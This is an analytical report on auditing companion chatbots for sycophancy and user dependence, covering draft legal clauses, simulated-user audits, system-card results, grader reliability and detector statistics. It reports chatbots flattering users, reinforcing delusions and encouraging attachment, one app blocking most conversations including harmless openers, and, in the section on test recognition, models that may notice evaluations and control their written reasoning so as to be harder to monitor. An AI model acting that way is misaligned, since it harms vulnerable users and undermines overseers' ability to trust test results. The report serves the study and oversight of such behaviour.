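The clause on validation covers a user's history because the operator decides where sessions end. Suppose a weaker rule limited the rise within each session to 0.25, and the app opened a new session after turn 5 of the candle conversation. The scores would go from 0.20 to 0.40 in one session and from 0.45 to 0.65 in the next. Both sessions would pass, each with a rise of 0.20, even though the scores rose by 0.45 overall.

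Memory lets the rise in agreement continue across chats. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* tests whether a user's claim from one chat returns when the user asks a neutral question in a later one. The grader looks for answers that treat the claim as a background assumption or no longer attribute it to the user. In either case, the assistant has carried its agreement into the new chat, even though the old messages are gone.

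A new session should reset a count only if it removes the cause of the harm. If the operator deletes everything the chatbot retained, the old conversation can no longer cause drift, so a drift count can return to zero. But the user still remembers the conversation, so counts for dependence should follow the user across sessions and across all the characters that one operator offers.

A regulator can't tell from transcripts alone whether a reset was real. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), a test of how well chatbots follow custom policies, lists a ban on storing information across sessions as one of the rules that require knowledge of the system. A clause that lets a reset clear the count must also require the operator to keep a record of what it deleted.

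### A clause on dependence

A clause about dependence can't be based on scores for the chatbot's replies, because dependence is a state of the user. The user's messages aren't enough to establish it either. The grading instructions from Sharma and colleagues don't count very long or intense conversations, or use across many areas of life, as dependence if the person still functions independently.

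*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, judges dependence by what the chatbot displaces. One user described using a chatbot almost daily while "giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". A transcript shows such losses only if the user mentions them. One participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told the chatbot that "it feels like I have no one else", but someone who isn't dependent might write the same words once, after a bad day.

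Questionnaires aren't a complete answer either. The questionnaire in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* included the statements "I find it difficult to control my use of AI chatbots" and "The use of AI chatbots has damaged my relationships". Neither significantly separated the young adults whom the study counted as dependent from the rest, even though both sound almost like a definition of dependence. The median answer in both groups was the lowest on the scale. The statement about control correlated with dependence at 0.34, so it may carry some information, but it isn't enough to decide a case.

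A workable clause would use behavioral signs to trigger a duty and would then measure outcomes to find out whether the duty helps:

> (a) If a user's history shows two or more of the signs of dependence listed in the code within any 30 days, the operator must, within 7 days, stop sending that user unprompted invitations and take the steps in the code.
>
> (b) Every six months, an independent body must use the code's questionnaire to survey a random sample of the operator's regular users. If more than 5% exceed the level set in the code, the operator must investigate, change the design and repeat the survey.

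Part (a) is a response rule counted in days instead of turns, and part (b) limits the share of users who exceed a set level. The signs could be those a gambling-style duty would use, such as a deleted and reopened account. The numbers are placeholders.

A student who uses the chatbot every night for homework and jokes about being addicted might show two signs without being dependent. Under part (a), that student would miss a few notifications, which is tolerable, but locking the account would not be. The steps in the code also shouldn't include suddenly changing the chatbot's personality, given how the Reddit user reacted when that happened. If a user with several signs asks for more warmth, the chatbot can stay kind while the operator stops trying to bring the user back.

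Users who show several signs may also be getting better. A widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might show them in the same month he starts seeing friends again. Unlike a count of signs, the survey in part (b) can detect that improvement.

Part (b) has a worse problem because an operator could improve its result by expelling lonely users. The survey should therefore include people who recently left or were removed. A companion for isolated people would also start with more dependent users than a homework helper, whatever its design. Where possible, the survey should compare users whom the operator randomly assigned to different versions, to measure the effect of the design.

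### Fixed numbers or a technical code?

A legislature could instead put every number in the statute. Operators would know their limits in advance, and there would be little to dispute in court. This suits a rule that requires a specific response to a clear trigger, such as one requiring a referral in the same turn as a suicidal statement.

A fixed numerical limit is less suitable for scores, because a drift limit of 0.15 means nothing without a particular grader. One grader might score two answers at 0.25 and 0.65, a drift of 0.40, while another scores the same answers at 0.40 and 0.50, a drift of 0.10. The conversation would fail under the first grader and pass under the second, although the chatbot had behaved no differently. If the grader named in a law became obsolete, replacing it would in effect change the law without a vote.

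The exact wording of the grader's questions also matters. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues measured this effect in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026). Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on four rules for replies about mental health. One required any reply to someone in crisis to include a recognized crisis resource. A language model answered factual questions about each exchange, and a program applied the rules to the answers. The researchers checked the rules against all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

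The team then revised both the rules and the questions. On 500 borderline health prompts, the share of replies the system blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. But applying the new rules to the old answers changed only one of the 500 outcomes. Most of the increase came from rewording the questions, which left the model unsure more often, and the system assumed the worst whenever the model was unsure. A law that fixed the rules but not the questions or the treatment of uncertain answers would have left the most important part unspecified.

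*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) shows what the entries in a technical code might look like. It turns New York laws into yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's reply, such as whether the reply implies that an employer may keep part of a worker's tips. A code for conversations could include the question of whether a reply urges the user to stay after the user has said goodbye, and treat each "yes" as an event in a rule about order or frequency. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation called Dynamic Condition Response graphs, which can express legal duties with exceptions and time conditions.

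The main danger of a code is false precision. *SoK* warns that when someone mistranslates a statement into a formula, a computer may produce a "confidently wrong certificate". Alamdari and colleagues mention the "Formalism Trap", in which a formal definition fails to capture a complex social idea. A companion chatbot might pass every probe and still isolate a child in a way nobody thought to list. Operators might also train their chatbots on the published probes, or lobby for a weak code.

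The law should back the code with an open standard, such as a duty not to foster dependence. An operator that passed the code's tests could presume that it met the standard, unless the regulator had evidence to the contrary, such as the operator's own research. The regulator could publish the test method and sample probes to give operators fair notice, but keep other probes of the same type secret so that operators couldn't prepare for them specifically.

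Legislators should still write into the statute the details that operators would gain most from redefining. Counts should cover a user's history rather than a single session, and tests for drift across that history should use a new account as the baseline. Legislators can write both provisions without knowing the right threshold.

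## How can an auditor test for such behavior before release?

Before release, nobody has talked to a new chatbot daily for months, so an auditor has to create the long conversations. Auditors usually use simulated users, which can hold thousands of conversations and play a suicidal teenager without putting a real one at risk.

### Running an audit with simulated users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind, called SIM-VAIL.

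They first defined 30 user profiles by combining five psychological vulnerabilities with six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. A user might want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something frightening, become a close companion, agree that symptoms are nothing serious, or treat suffering as admirable. Three psychiatrists wrote the profiles.

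Next, they turned each profile into instructions for a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For example, the depressed user who wants a companion hints that nobody else listens and asks whether it can always come back to the chatbot. They told the simulated users to steer the chatbot toward a safety failure, but not to ask outright for steps to self-harm, violence or crime.

Each profile then had three conversations with each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, 810 in total. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. The median length was eight turns.

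One grader scored each turn separately, and another scored the whole conversation. Both were Claude models, and both rated 13 kinds of mental health risk, including encouraging dependence and reinforcing false beliefs, from 1 to 10. The main score was for concerning behavior overall.

Every chatbot faced the same 30 profiles, so the researchers could compare their scores directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02 (lower is better), GPT-5 came second with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, the researchers tested it again with GPT-5 as both simulated user and grader. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02, though the two scores come from different setups.

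Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania. They did much better with users who had OCD, except when those users sought dependence or help with a risky plan. Simulated users with no vulnerability pursued the same six aims and drew significantly less concerning behavior. An audit that used only these users would have missed much of the problem.

### Four kinds of trajectory

Concerning behavior increased as conversations went on. The rise was steeper for mania and psychosis than for the other vulnerabilities, and it came earlier when users wanted dependence or glorification.

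Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the 810 trajectories into four types using k-means clustering, which groups sequences with similar shapes. Different measures suit different types.

| Trajectory | Concerning behavior | Measure likely to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Hardly rose | None needed |
| Gradual escalation | Built up over the turns | Slope |
| Early escalation | Appeared after the first turn and stayed high | Cap on each reply |
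| Recovery | Rose, then fell | Time to first breach, with a recovery limit |

The boundaries between these types are blurry. The researchers tried three to ten groups and chose four because it had the best silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. But four groups scored only 0.323, where 1 would be perfect separation, and three groups scored 0.305. The researchers had also filled in the missing turns of conversations that stopped early by repeating each conversation's last score. When they let those conversations continue to ten turns instead, 83.5% stayed in the same group.

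The simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail and may have pushed harder over time, so the rise is not necessarily drift. Two further experiments, which both started from the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more, help separate the causes. When the researchers softened the user message just before that reply, the chatbot's new reply was much safer. When they replaced the reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation continue, the next five replies scored about 0.41 points lower.

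A chatbot's own mistakes seem to make later ones somewhat worse. But the simulated user also wrote new messages after the safer reply, and those may explain part of the improvement. So an auditor would still need to repeat a probe question during the conversation to establish drift.

The turn-level grader saw only one user message and the reply to it, so the rise means individual replies became worse. An auditor could not detect a harm like the lonely child's from such scores.

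### Replaying real conversations

An auditor can test a model on messages from real users instead of simulated ones. *EUDAIMONIA* includes 229 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of anonymized conversations with ChatGPT. For each user message, the tested model receives the real conversation up to and including that message and writes the next reply. A grader then applies 728 checks, such as whether the model flatters the user unprompted or fails to tell someone who treats it as a person that it is an AI. The model fails a check if any of its replies in that conversation fails it.

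Of the 16 models tested, Grok 4.7 failed the fewest checks (20.1%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (24.0%). Grok 4.7 failed at least one check in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% of single opening messages. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so this difference doesn't show that its replies got worse.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but eleventh and fourteenth in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often there. The two rankings correlated at 0.73 overall, so a test of first replies is a reasonable guide to most models but a poor one to these two.

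The researchers keep these conversations secret so that developers can't prepare for them. The method's main weakness is that the user's messages are fixed. If the tested model challenges the user at turn 2, the message at turn 3 still responds to ChatGPT's original reply. The history also contains ChatGPT's replies instead of the tested model's own. A replay can therefore show how a model continues a conversation that is already going wrong, but not whether the model would have let it go wrong.

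### What the laboratories report

AI companies run multi-turn tests and publish some results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In the tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, policy experts specify a simulated user's character, goals and tactics, another Claude model writes the user's messages, and a grader applies a rubric written for the kind of risk being tested. The score is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

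Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.3% of risky single requests about suicide and self-harm but handled only 60% of conversations on those topics appropriately. The conversations contained different and probably harder material, so the gap doesn't measure how much the model's behavior worsens as a conversation goes on. Still, a nearly perfect score on single requests is weak evidence of good performance in conversation. Reviewers also saw the model sometimes relax a limit it had already set, which Anthropic lists as an area for improvement. The card's mental health section covers self-harm and disordered eating but not emotional dependence.

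OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance, which look for replies that violate its policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 the next month, it said its offline tests typically used very long conversations that already contained bad replies from older models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on mental health tests with adversarial simulated users.

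OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal a danger that typically no single message does. It also gives a separate emotional reliance score for users under 18, since Astra is supposed to avoid presenting itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. Astra scored better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

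These tests measure whether replies follow OpenAI's policy, not whether teenagers become dependent, and OpenAI warns that the under-18 results don't estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use. Comparisons between models can also mislead. The company built its main safety benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model could look better partly because it fails on different cases.

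### Testing the model or the product

Most audits test a model through its API, the interface that other software uses. The public uses an app, which may add a system prompt, memory and filters that block some messages. The app can also use a different model from the one the auditor tested.

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested both routes. The team at McGill University had a language model try to elicit harmful content from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in conversations of up to 20 turns, in English and French. The content fell into six categories of harm from a Canadian bill, including material that could induce a child to self-harm. The attacking model succeeded in 145 of 420 conversations, or 35%. This tests resistance to a determined attacker and provides little evidence about dependence, but the comparison between the two routes is useful for any audit.

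| Failure measured | Through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini gave harmful content (Steel and colleagues) | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT gave harmful content (Steel and colleagues) | 62% | 38% |
| Claude gave harmful content (Steel and colleagues) | 2% | About 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 mishandled a self-harm conversation (Anthropic) | 40% | 6% |

The ChatGPT app mostly served a smaller model than the one the researchers tested through the API, so they can't tell whether the app's safeguards or the change of model explains the difference in results. Anthropic's app figure comes from a test that used a near-final system prompt but not the monitoring the company adds in production.

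Meta AI had no public API at the time. Its app failed only 5% of the time, but it blocked 87% of conversations, often at a harmless opening message. An auditor who counted only failures would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused to talk. An audit therefore needs harmless conversations too, such as a child asking how to make friends.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, found that a chatbot can behave better or worse through the API than in the app. Research assistants copied a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand, for 20 turns at a time, and compared the results with the API. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. OpenAI's documentation presented the API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models,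 but an auditor can't test through the API and apply a standard correction, because the direction of the difference varies by model.

Results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark measured about ten times as much negative as positive behavior from ChatGPT-5 through the API. Two months later, Kirgis and colleagues used the same prompts and API name and found roughly the reverse.

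Steel and colleagues saw a smaller change when Google updated a Gemini model, with the overall failure rate rising only from 58% to 62%. But successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 attempts to 4 of 12, while successful cyberbullying attacks rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. An operator should therefore repeat an audit after changing the model, and the auditor should report each kind of harm separately.

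Testing the finished app is slow because somebody has to paste messages or automate a browser. Operators could make testing much easier by giving auditors automated access to the complete app, along with a record of which model wrote each reply. The auditor should still run some conversations from ordinary accounts to check that the public gets the same app.

### How realistic are simulated users?

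Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors in Britain and the United States rate how realistic the simulated users' messages were. The average rating was 4.15 out of 5, and the doctors called only 1% of the messages clearly artificial.

These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, partly because people are bad at spotting messages written by a model. When seven annotators for *EUDAIMONIA* compared real opening messages with rewritten ones that had passed a naturalness check, they chose the real message only 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

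The doctors also saw only one message and reply at a time, so they couldn't judge whether a whole conversation was believable. In one test by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then said it was in an ambulance and later at the hospital, seemingly chatting with ChatGPT throughout. Each message might seem genuine by itself, but the sequence is very unlikely.

An auditor could statistically compare how often simulated and real users leave, change the subject, and take advice. A simulated user told to seek dependence may keep at it for ten turns, whereas a real child might leave for dinner.

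Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't cover every kind of patient. That is reasonable for the range of failures but not for how often they occur, because the simulated users were trying to cause failures and real users with the same profiles might see fewer. An audit meant to estimate how often failures occur should also include users who aren't trying to cause them, such as a lonely child who sometimes agrees to call a friend.

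### How well do graders agree with clinicians?

The same doctors also scored how concerning the chatbots' replies were. Their scores correlated with the automated grader's at 0.49. Where two doctors rated the same exchange, their scores correlated at only 0.41.

The grader therefore agreed with a doctor slightly better than another doctor did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a single doctor's rating contains a lot of noise. If two doctors' ratings correlate at r, even a perfect grader would correlate with one doctor at only √r, or about 0.64 here. Dividing by that ceiling gives a rough estimate of how well the grader would agree with the average of a very large number of doctors:

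0.49 / √0.41 ≈ 0.77.

That is good enough to compare chatbots over hundreds of conversations, but not to decide a close case. For a disputed conversation, a regulator could average several clinicians. With k of them, the reliability of the average is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is 0.78 for five clinicians when r is 0.41.

The doctors again judged single exchanges, so their ratings don't validate the grader's scores for whole conversations. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. The main human check on the whole-conversation scores came from the study's first author, a psychiatrist, who scored a third of the conversations. His scores agreed well with the grader's (an intraclass correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). It is fair to call the framework "clinically validated" for single exchanges, but the term overstates the evidence for whole conversations.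 Microsoft AI, which employs one of the authors, funded the doctors' ratings, though the audit didn't include Microsoft's chatbot.

Two graders from different companies, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, agreed closely on overall risk (0.91). Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace human checks. Models also scored their own replies about 0.9 points less concerning than other models did, so an auditor should never use the tested model as its own grader.

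### Can an auditor compress three months into a day?

The audits above all used short histories. Weilnhammer and colleagues stopped at ten turns. Steel and colleagues allowed twenty, as did Kirgis and colleagues. Both teams used new accounts or temporary chats, so neither tested memory.

An auditor can test much of a chatbot's behavior over three months in far less time, because the model tracks the passage of time only through the text it receives. With access to the full product, an auditor could move the system's clock forward, run ninety short sessions in a row, and let the memory system save and restore its notes between them. The auditor could then check whether praise grew stronger from one session to the next, or how often the chatbot said it had missed the user. Without control of the clock, the auditor would have to set up test accounts months in advance.

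The amount of text is a bigger obstacle. An audit of 3,000 simulated children who each talked to a companion chatbot for ten turns on each of ninety evenings would need 2.7 million turns, compared with 6,329 in SIM-VAIL.

A faster approach is to start from a prewritten history, as OpenAI does when it seeds tests with bad replies from older models. The auditor can then test turn 200 without running the first 199. But a prewritten history may contain mistakes the new model would never make, or omit mistakes it would make. An auditor could run a few conversations in full and check whether the results are similar.

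Before release, an auditor can use simulated users to test how a chatbot treats someone who shows signs of dependence. Finding out whether the chatbot causes dependence requires trials with people, because no amount of computing can shorten the time it takes to affect them. A simulated child becomes attached only as far as its instructions lead it to, so its attachment isn't evidence of what the chatbot would do to a real child.

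### What if the model recognizes the test?

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would with the public. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked their audit conversations for such recognition and found none, but they could only detect it if it showed up in the transcript.

OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. A tester can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being graded, but a model may notice the test without mentioning it. This check is less reliable with newer models. OpenAI found that Astra could control the content of its written reasoning better than its predecessor could. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1's underlying model was among the best it had tested at controlling its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may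 be harder to monitor.

An auditor can make it harder for a chatbot to recognize a test by replaying real users' messages, using ordinary accounts, and mixing harmless conversations with risky ones. The auditor could also vary how obvious the test is. If the chatbot behaves much better with an unconvincing simulated user than with a convincing one, the test results are probably too favorable.

### How many conversations are enough?

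Suppose an auditor runs n independent conversations and finds no breach. The 95% upper bound on the true breach rate, p, is the value at which the chance of that result falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To show that a chatbot breaches a rule in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, the auditor needs about 3,000 conversations without a breach. If one breach turns up, the upper bound on the breach rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations tested, and the auditor needs about 4,700 conversations in total.

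Many published tests are far smaller. On claude.ai, the earlier Claude Fable 5 responded appropriately in 100% of Anthropic's test conversations about self-harm. Anthropic's published margins of error suggest that this test used about 50 conversations, if those margins are ordinary 95% intervals. Even with no failures in 50 conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%.

A single run of each test is even weaker evidence. Steel and colleagues ran most of their tests up to three times, and in 27% of cases (50% for Gemini) the chatbot passed some runs and failed others. The attacker wrote new messages each time, which contributed to this variation, but a chatbot that passed once could easily fail the next attempt.

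An auditor might hope to save money by counting turns instead of conversations. But turns in the same conversation resemble one another. If there are k conversations of m turns each, and ρ is the correlation between turns in the same conversation, the number of independent turns that would carry the same information is

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 300 conversations of 20 turns and a correlation of 0.5,

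n_eff = 6,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 571.

If none of the 6,000 replies broke a cap on single replies, the auditor could claim a breach rate below about 0.5% of replies. The bound is higher than 3/6,000, or 0.05%, because replies in the same conversation are correlated. Longer conversations would barely help, because with 300 conversations and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of replies can never exceed 300/0.5 = 600. For a conversation-level rule, each conversation gives only one pass or fail, so n is 300 and the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

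An auditor needs to test more conversations if the grader misses some breaches. If the grader detects only a share d of real breaches, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so missing half of them doubles the required sample to 6,000 conversations. False alarms instead add work for the people who check flagged conversations. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations would give them about 30 false alarms to check in a sample of 3,000.

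Repeating the same few profiles has the same problem as counting turns. In SIM-VAIL, scores for repeated conversations between the same profile and the same chatbot had an intraclass correlation of 0.75. Part of that reflects differences between chatbots, but suppose it also held for breaches by a single chatbot. Then 3,000 conversations with 30 profiles, 100 for each, would tell an auditor about as much about users in general as

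3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.75) ≈ 40

independent conversations. With 1,000 profiles and three conversations for each, the figure would be 1,200. An auditor who can afford 3,000 conversations should therefore spend much of the effort on writing more kinds of user.

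## How can compliance be checked on real conversations?

Simulated users can't become dependent, and real users bring problems that no tester thought of, so a regulator also needs evidence from the product in use. An operator's records contain what the chatbot wrote and what its users wrote, and in November 2026 researchers published a way to score each.

### Scoring the chatbot's replies

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) look for eight things a chatbot might write that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm, rather than trying to detect the harm itself. In four of them, the chatbot presents itself as human-like by claiming consciousness, emotions, a body or a life history. In the other four, it asks the user to stay or return for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever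 happens, or helps the user spy on someone.

The definitions are narrow. "I miss you" counts as a claim of emotion, and asking a child to come back because the chatbot would be lonely counts as reinforcing attachment. A neutral offer to talk again counts as neither. The method would therefore flag the lonely child's companion for saying it missed the child, but not for promising to stay available.

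Their best detector works in two steps. A lightweight statistical model screens every reply, and a language model judges only the suspicious ones. The detector flags a reply if both agree. On test replies that a person had labeled, an average of 86% of its flags were right (precision), and it found an average of 76% of the real instances (recall). On a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, the screening step cut the language model's work by 97.1%.

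These results come mostly from artificial conversations, and only one person supplied the human labels. On real excerpts from Replika, precision was about 76%, with a wide margin of error. Role-play caused particular trouble. The language model alone flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies for claiming to have a body, and most of those contained stage directions such as "hugs you". On WildChat, the two-step detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the language model alone flagged only 0.4%, which is odd because the detector can flag only what the language model confirms. A regulator would want that explained before relying on either figure.

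Akpinar and colleagues then looked for patterns across turns in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations in DelusionEval, the test that Moore and colleagues built from the chat logs of harmed users. The detector flagged 14.9% of the replies. Once it had flagged a behavior, it was more likely to flag the same behavior in the next reply, at rates ranging from about 3.6 times the base rate for claims of emotion to 7.3 times for reinforcing attachment. Different behaviors also tended to appear together in the same reply.

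The researchers conclude that a single detection is weak evidence of harm, while repeated or combined detections say more about where a conversation is going. That seems right, but the clustering doesn't show that one plea leads to another. Suppose a chatbot pleads with the user in half its replies in one conversation out of ten, and never in the rest. The base rate is 5%. After any plea, the chance of another in the next reply is 50%, or ten times the base rate, even if the chatbot in effect tosses a coin each time. In general, if p is the rate within a conversation and replies within it are independent, the increase is

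E[p²] / (E[p])²,

which exceeds 1 whenever conversations differ. The conversations in DelusionEval probably differ more than most, because Moore and colleagues selected stretches that showed particular behaviors, and those stretches could overlap.

The distinction may not matter much for enforcement. A regulator looking for conversations in which a chatbot keeps pleading can count the pleas without knowing what caused them. Akpinar and colleagues say that learning which patterns predict harm would require a separate study that follows users over time.

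### Scoring what users write

Counting the chatbot's pleas doesn't show how the user responded to them. Nguyen and colleagues, whose donated conversations showed how sparse the signs of overreliance can be, wrote a taxonomy that separates a user's behavior from its consequences. It has 14 signs of overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified, and 35 kinds of harm, such as losing confidence in one's own judgment. A harm counts only if the conversation links it to the chatbot, so a user's sadness about a bereavement would not count on its own.

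Between three and five people labeled each transcript. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median α was 0.76 across the 36 codes for which they could calculate it. Agreement was lowest, at 0.53, for compulsive return, where a user keeps coming back despite trying not to.

The researchers then tested whether three open models could reproduce the human labels. For 12 of the 14 signs, at least one combination of model and instructions met their standard. They picked the best of many combinations using the same conversations they tested on, so results would probably be worse on new conversations. Several signs also came from only two to four transcripts.

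The models completely failed to detect the remaining two signs, compulsive return and having no need to talk to other people. These are close to the definition of dependence, so a regulator would care about them more than most. They were also the rarest, with one and five examples, so it is unclear whether models could learn to spot them. Detecting compulsive return may not require a language model, since an operator's log of session times would show if someone opened the app at 2 a.m. nine nights in a row. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using such records alongside users' own reports.

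Role-play also makes compliance hard to check. The researchers removed 41 of 155 transcripts because they consisted only of storytelling, in which "I can't live without you" may be a character's line. A regulator couldn't exclude a quarter of a companion chatbot's traffic, particularly if operators could then escape monitoring by labeling a product as fiction.

### What companies have measured

Only operators can apply such methods to millions of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week.

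OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that later ones might not be comparable, because its definitions and methods would change. Its 2026 posts on mental health gave no new figure for attachment. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, so the same share would now be at least 1.35 million people. But OpenAI said its October update had cut undesired replies about emotional reliance by around 80%, and the share may have changed since.

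A weekly figure also doesn't show whether users are having a bad week or have a lasting dependence. If the same people made up the 0.15% every week, they would be a small group with a serious, lasting problem. If the 0.15% were drawn at random each week, about 7.5% of users would show signs of attachment at some point in a year, most of them briefly. For outsiders to tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to publish how many users remain in the group from one week to the next.

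Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models label conversations, group similar ones and write summaries, so researchers needn't read the originals. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and for warning signs such as dependency.

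Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the three severe forms, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. In 0.048%, a user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief. The sampling error on that last figure is small, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%, but the interval doesn't account for labeling errors, which could be far larger. The first screening step alone missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers say their results give a broad picture rather than precise rates.

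The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up around 40% of use, so an operator could lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers. A regulator should compare two operators within each subject, and could start from the grading instructions, which Sharma and colleagues published for that purpose.

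The researchers also found that users gave conversations with this potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, so complaints and ratings are a poor way to find such harm. Among rated conversations, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether this was due to changes in the model, the users or which conversations people chose to rate.

The lonely child would not show up in either company's figures. Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation separately, so they would have treated ninety evenings of mild conversation as unrelated.

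### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an operator builds a detector for dependent users. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of dependent users it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of other users it correctly leaves alone. If a share π of users are dependent, the chance that a flagged user really is dependent is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)).

Suppose π is OpenAI's 0.15% and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which would be very good for a judgment this subjective. Among a million users, 1,500 are dependent, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%.

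When a behavior is rare, most of the messages that even an accurate detector flags can be false positives. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing it to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Published accuracy figures can hide it. Nguyen and colleagues tested their models on sets in which one message in five was a real example, and warned that precision would differ in ordinary use. For claims that the chatbot is the user's only source of support or understanding, their best model scored 0.957 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would score about the same on such a set, and 96% of its flags would be correct. In the full collection, only 16 of the 12,726 user messages contained such a claim, and at that rate about 11% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

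If the detector's mistakes are independent from week to week, acting only on users flagged in two separate weeks raises the share of correct flags in the first example from 12% to 92%. But real mistakes tend to recur. A teenager writing a long romance with the chatbot, for example, may trigger the detector every week. If half of the wrongly flagged users are flagged again the following week, the share rises only to about 20%.

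So a flag can justify a mild response, such as suspending notifications that invite the user back, but not telling parents that their child is dependent. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that more intrusive interventions should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. Akpinar and colleagues advise against using their detector to judge individual users at all.

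Compliance is easier to check when a rule covers what a chatbot writes rather than how it affects the user. If the law forbids telling a minor "I missed you", an inspector can check a flagged transcript for those words. But the inspector can't determine from any transcript whether the child is dependent on the chatbot.

### Auditing rates instead of people

A detector that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still measure how common a problem is. If f is the share of users it flags, the estimated share who are dependent is

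(f − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

In the example, f is 1.13%, and the formula correctly returns 0.15%. But the formula is accurate only if the auditor knows the specificity almost exactly. If the true specificity were 98.9% and the auditor believed it was 99%, the estimate would be 0.26%, nearly double the real figure. An operator just under a legal limit could be taken to court because of an error that small in the grader's assumed specificity.

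Comparisons are more reliable, because a constant rate of false alarms cancels out. Suppose an operator randomly assigns a million users to one version of its chatbot and a million to another, and the detector flags 1.13% of the first group and 1.27% of the second. Dividing the difference by s + c − 1, which is 0.89, gives an increase of about 0.15 percentage points, so dependence has doubled. With groups that large, chance would almost never produce such a gap. The comparison fails if the new version also changes how often the detector makes mistakes, for example by encouraging more role-play.

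An auditor can also have clinicians review a random sample of flagged users. If they reviewed 1,000 of the 11,335 flagged users and confirmed 119, the share of correct flags would be between about 10% and 14%. Correctly flagged users would then make up 0.11% to 0.16% of all users, an estimate that requires no assumption about specificity. This is a minimum for the share of users who are dependent, because the detector misses some. Finding those by reviewing unflagged users would take far more work, since only about one in 6,600 would be a missed case.

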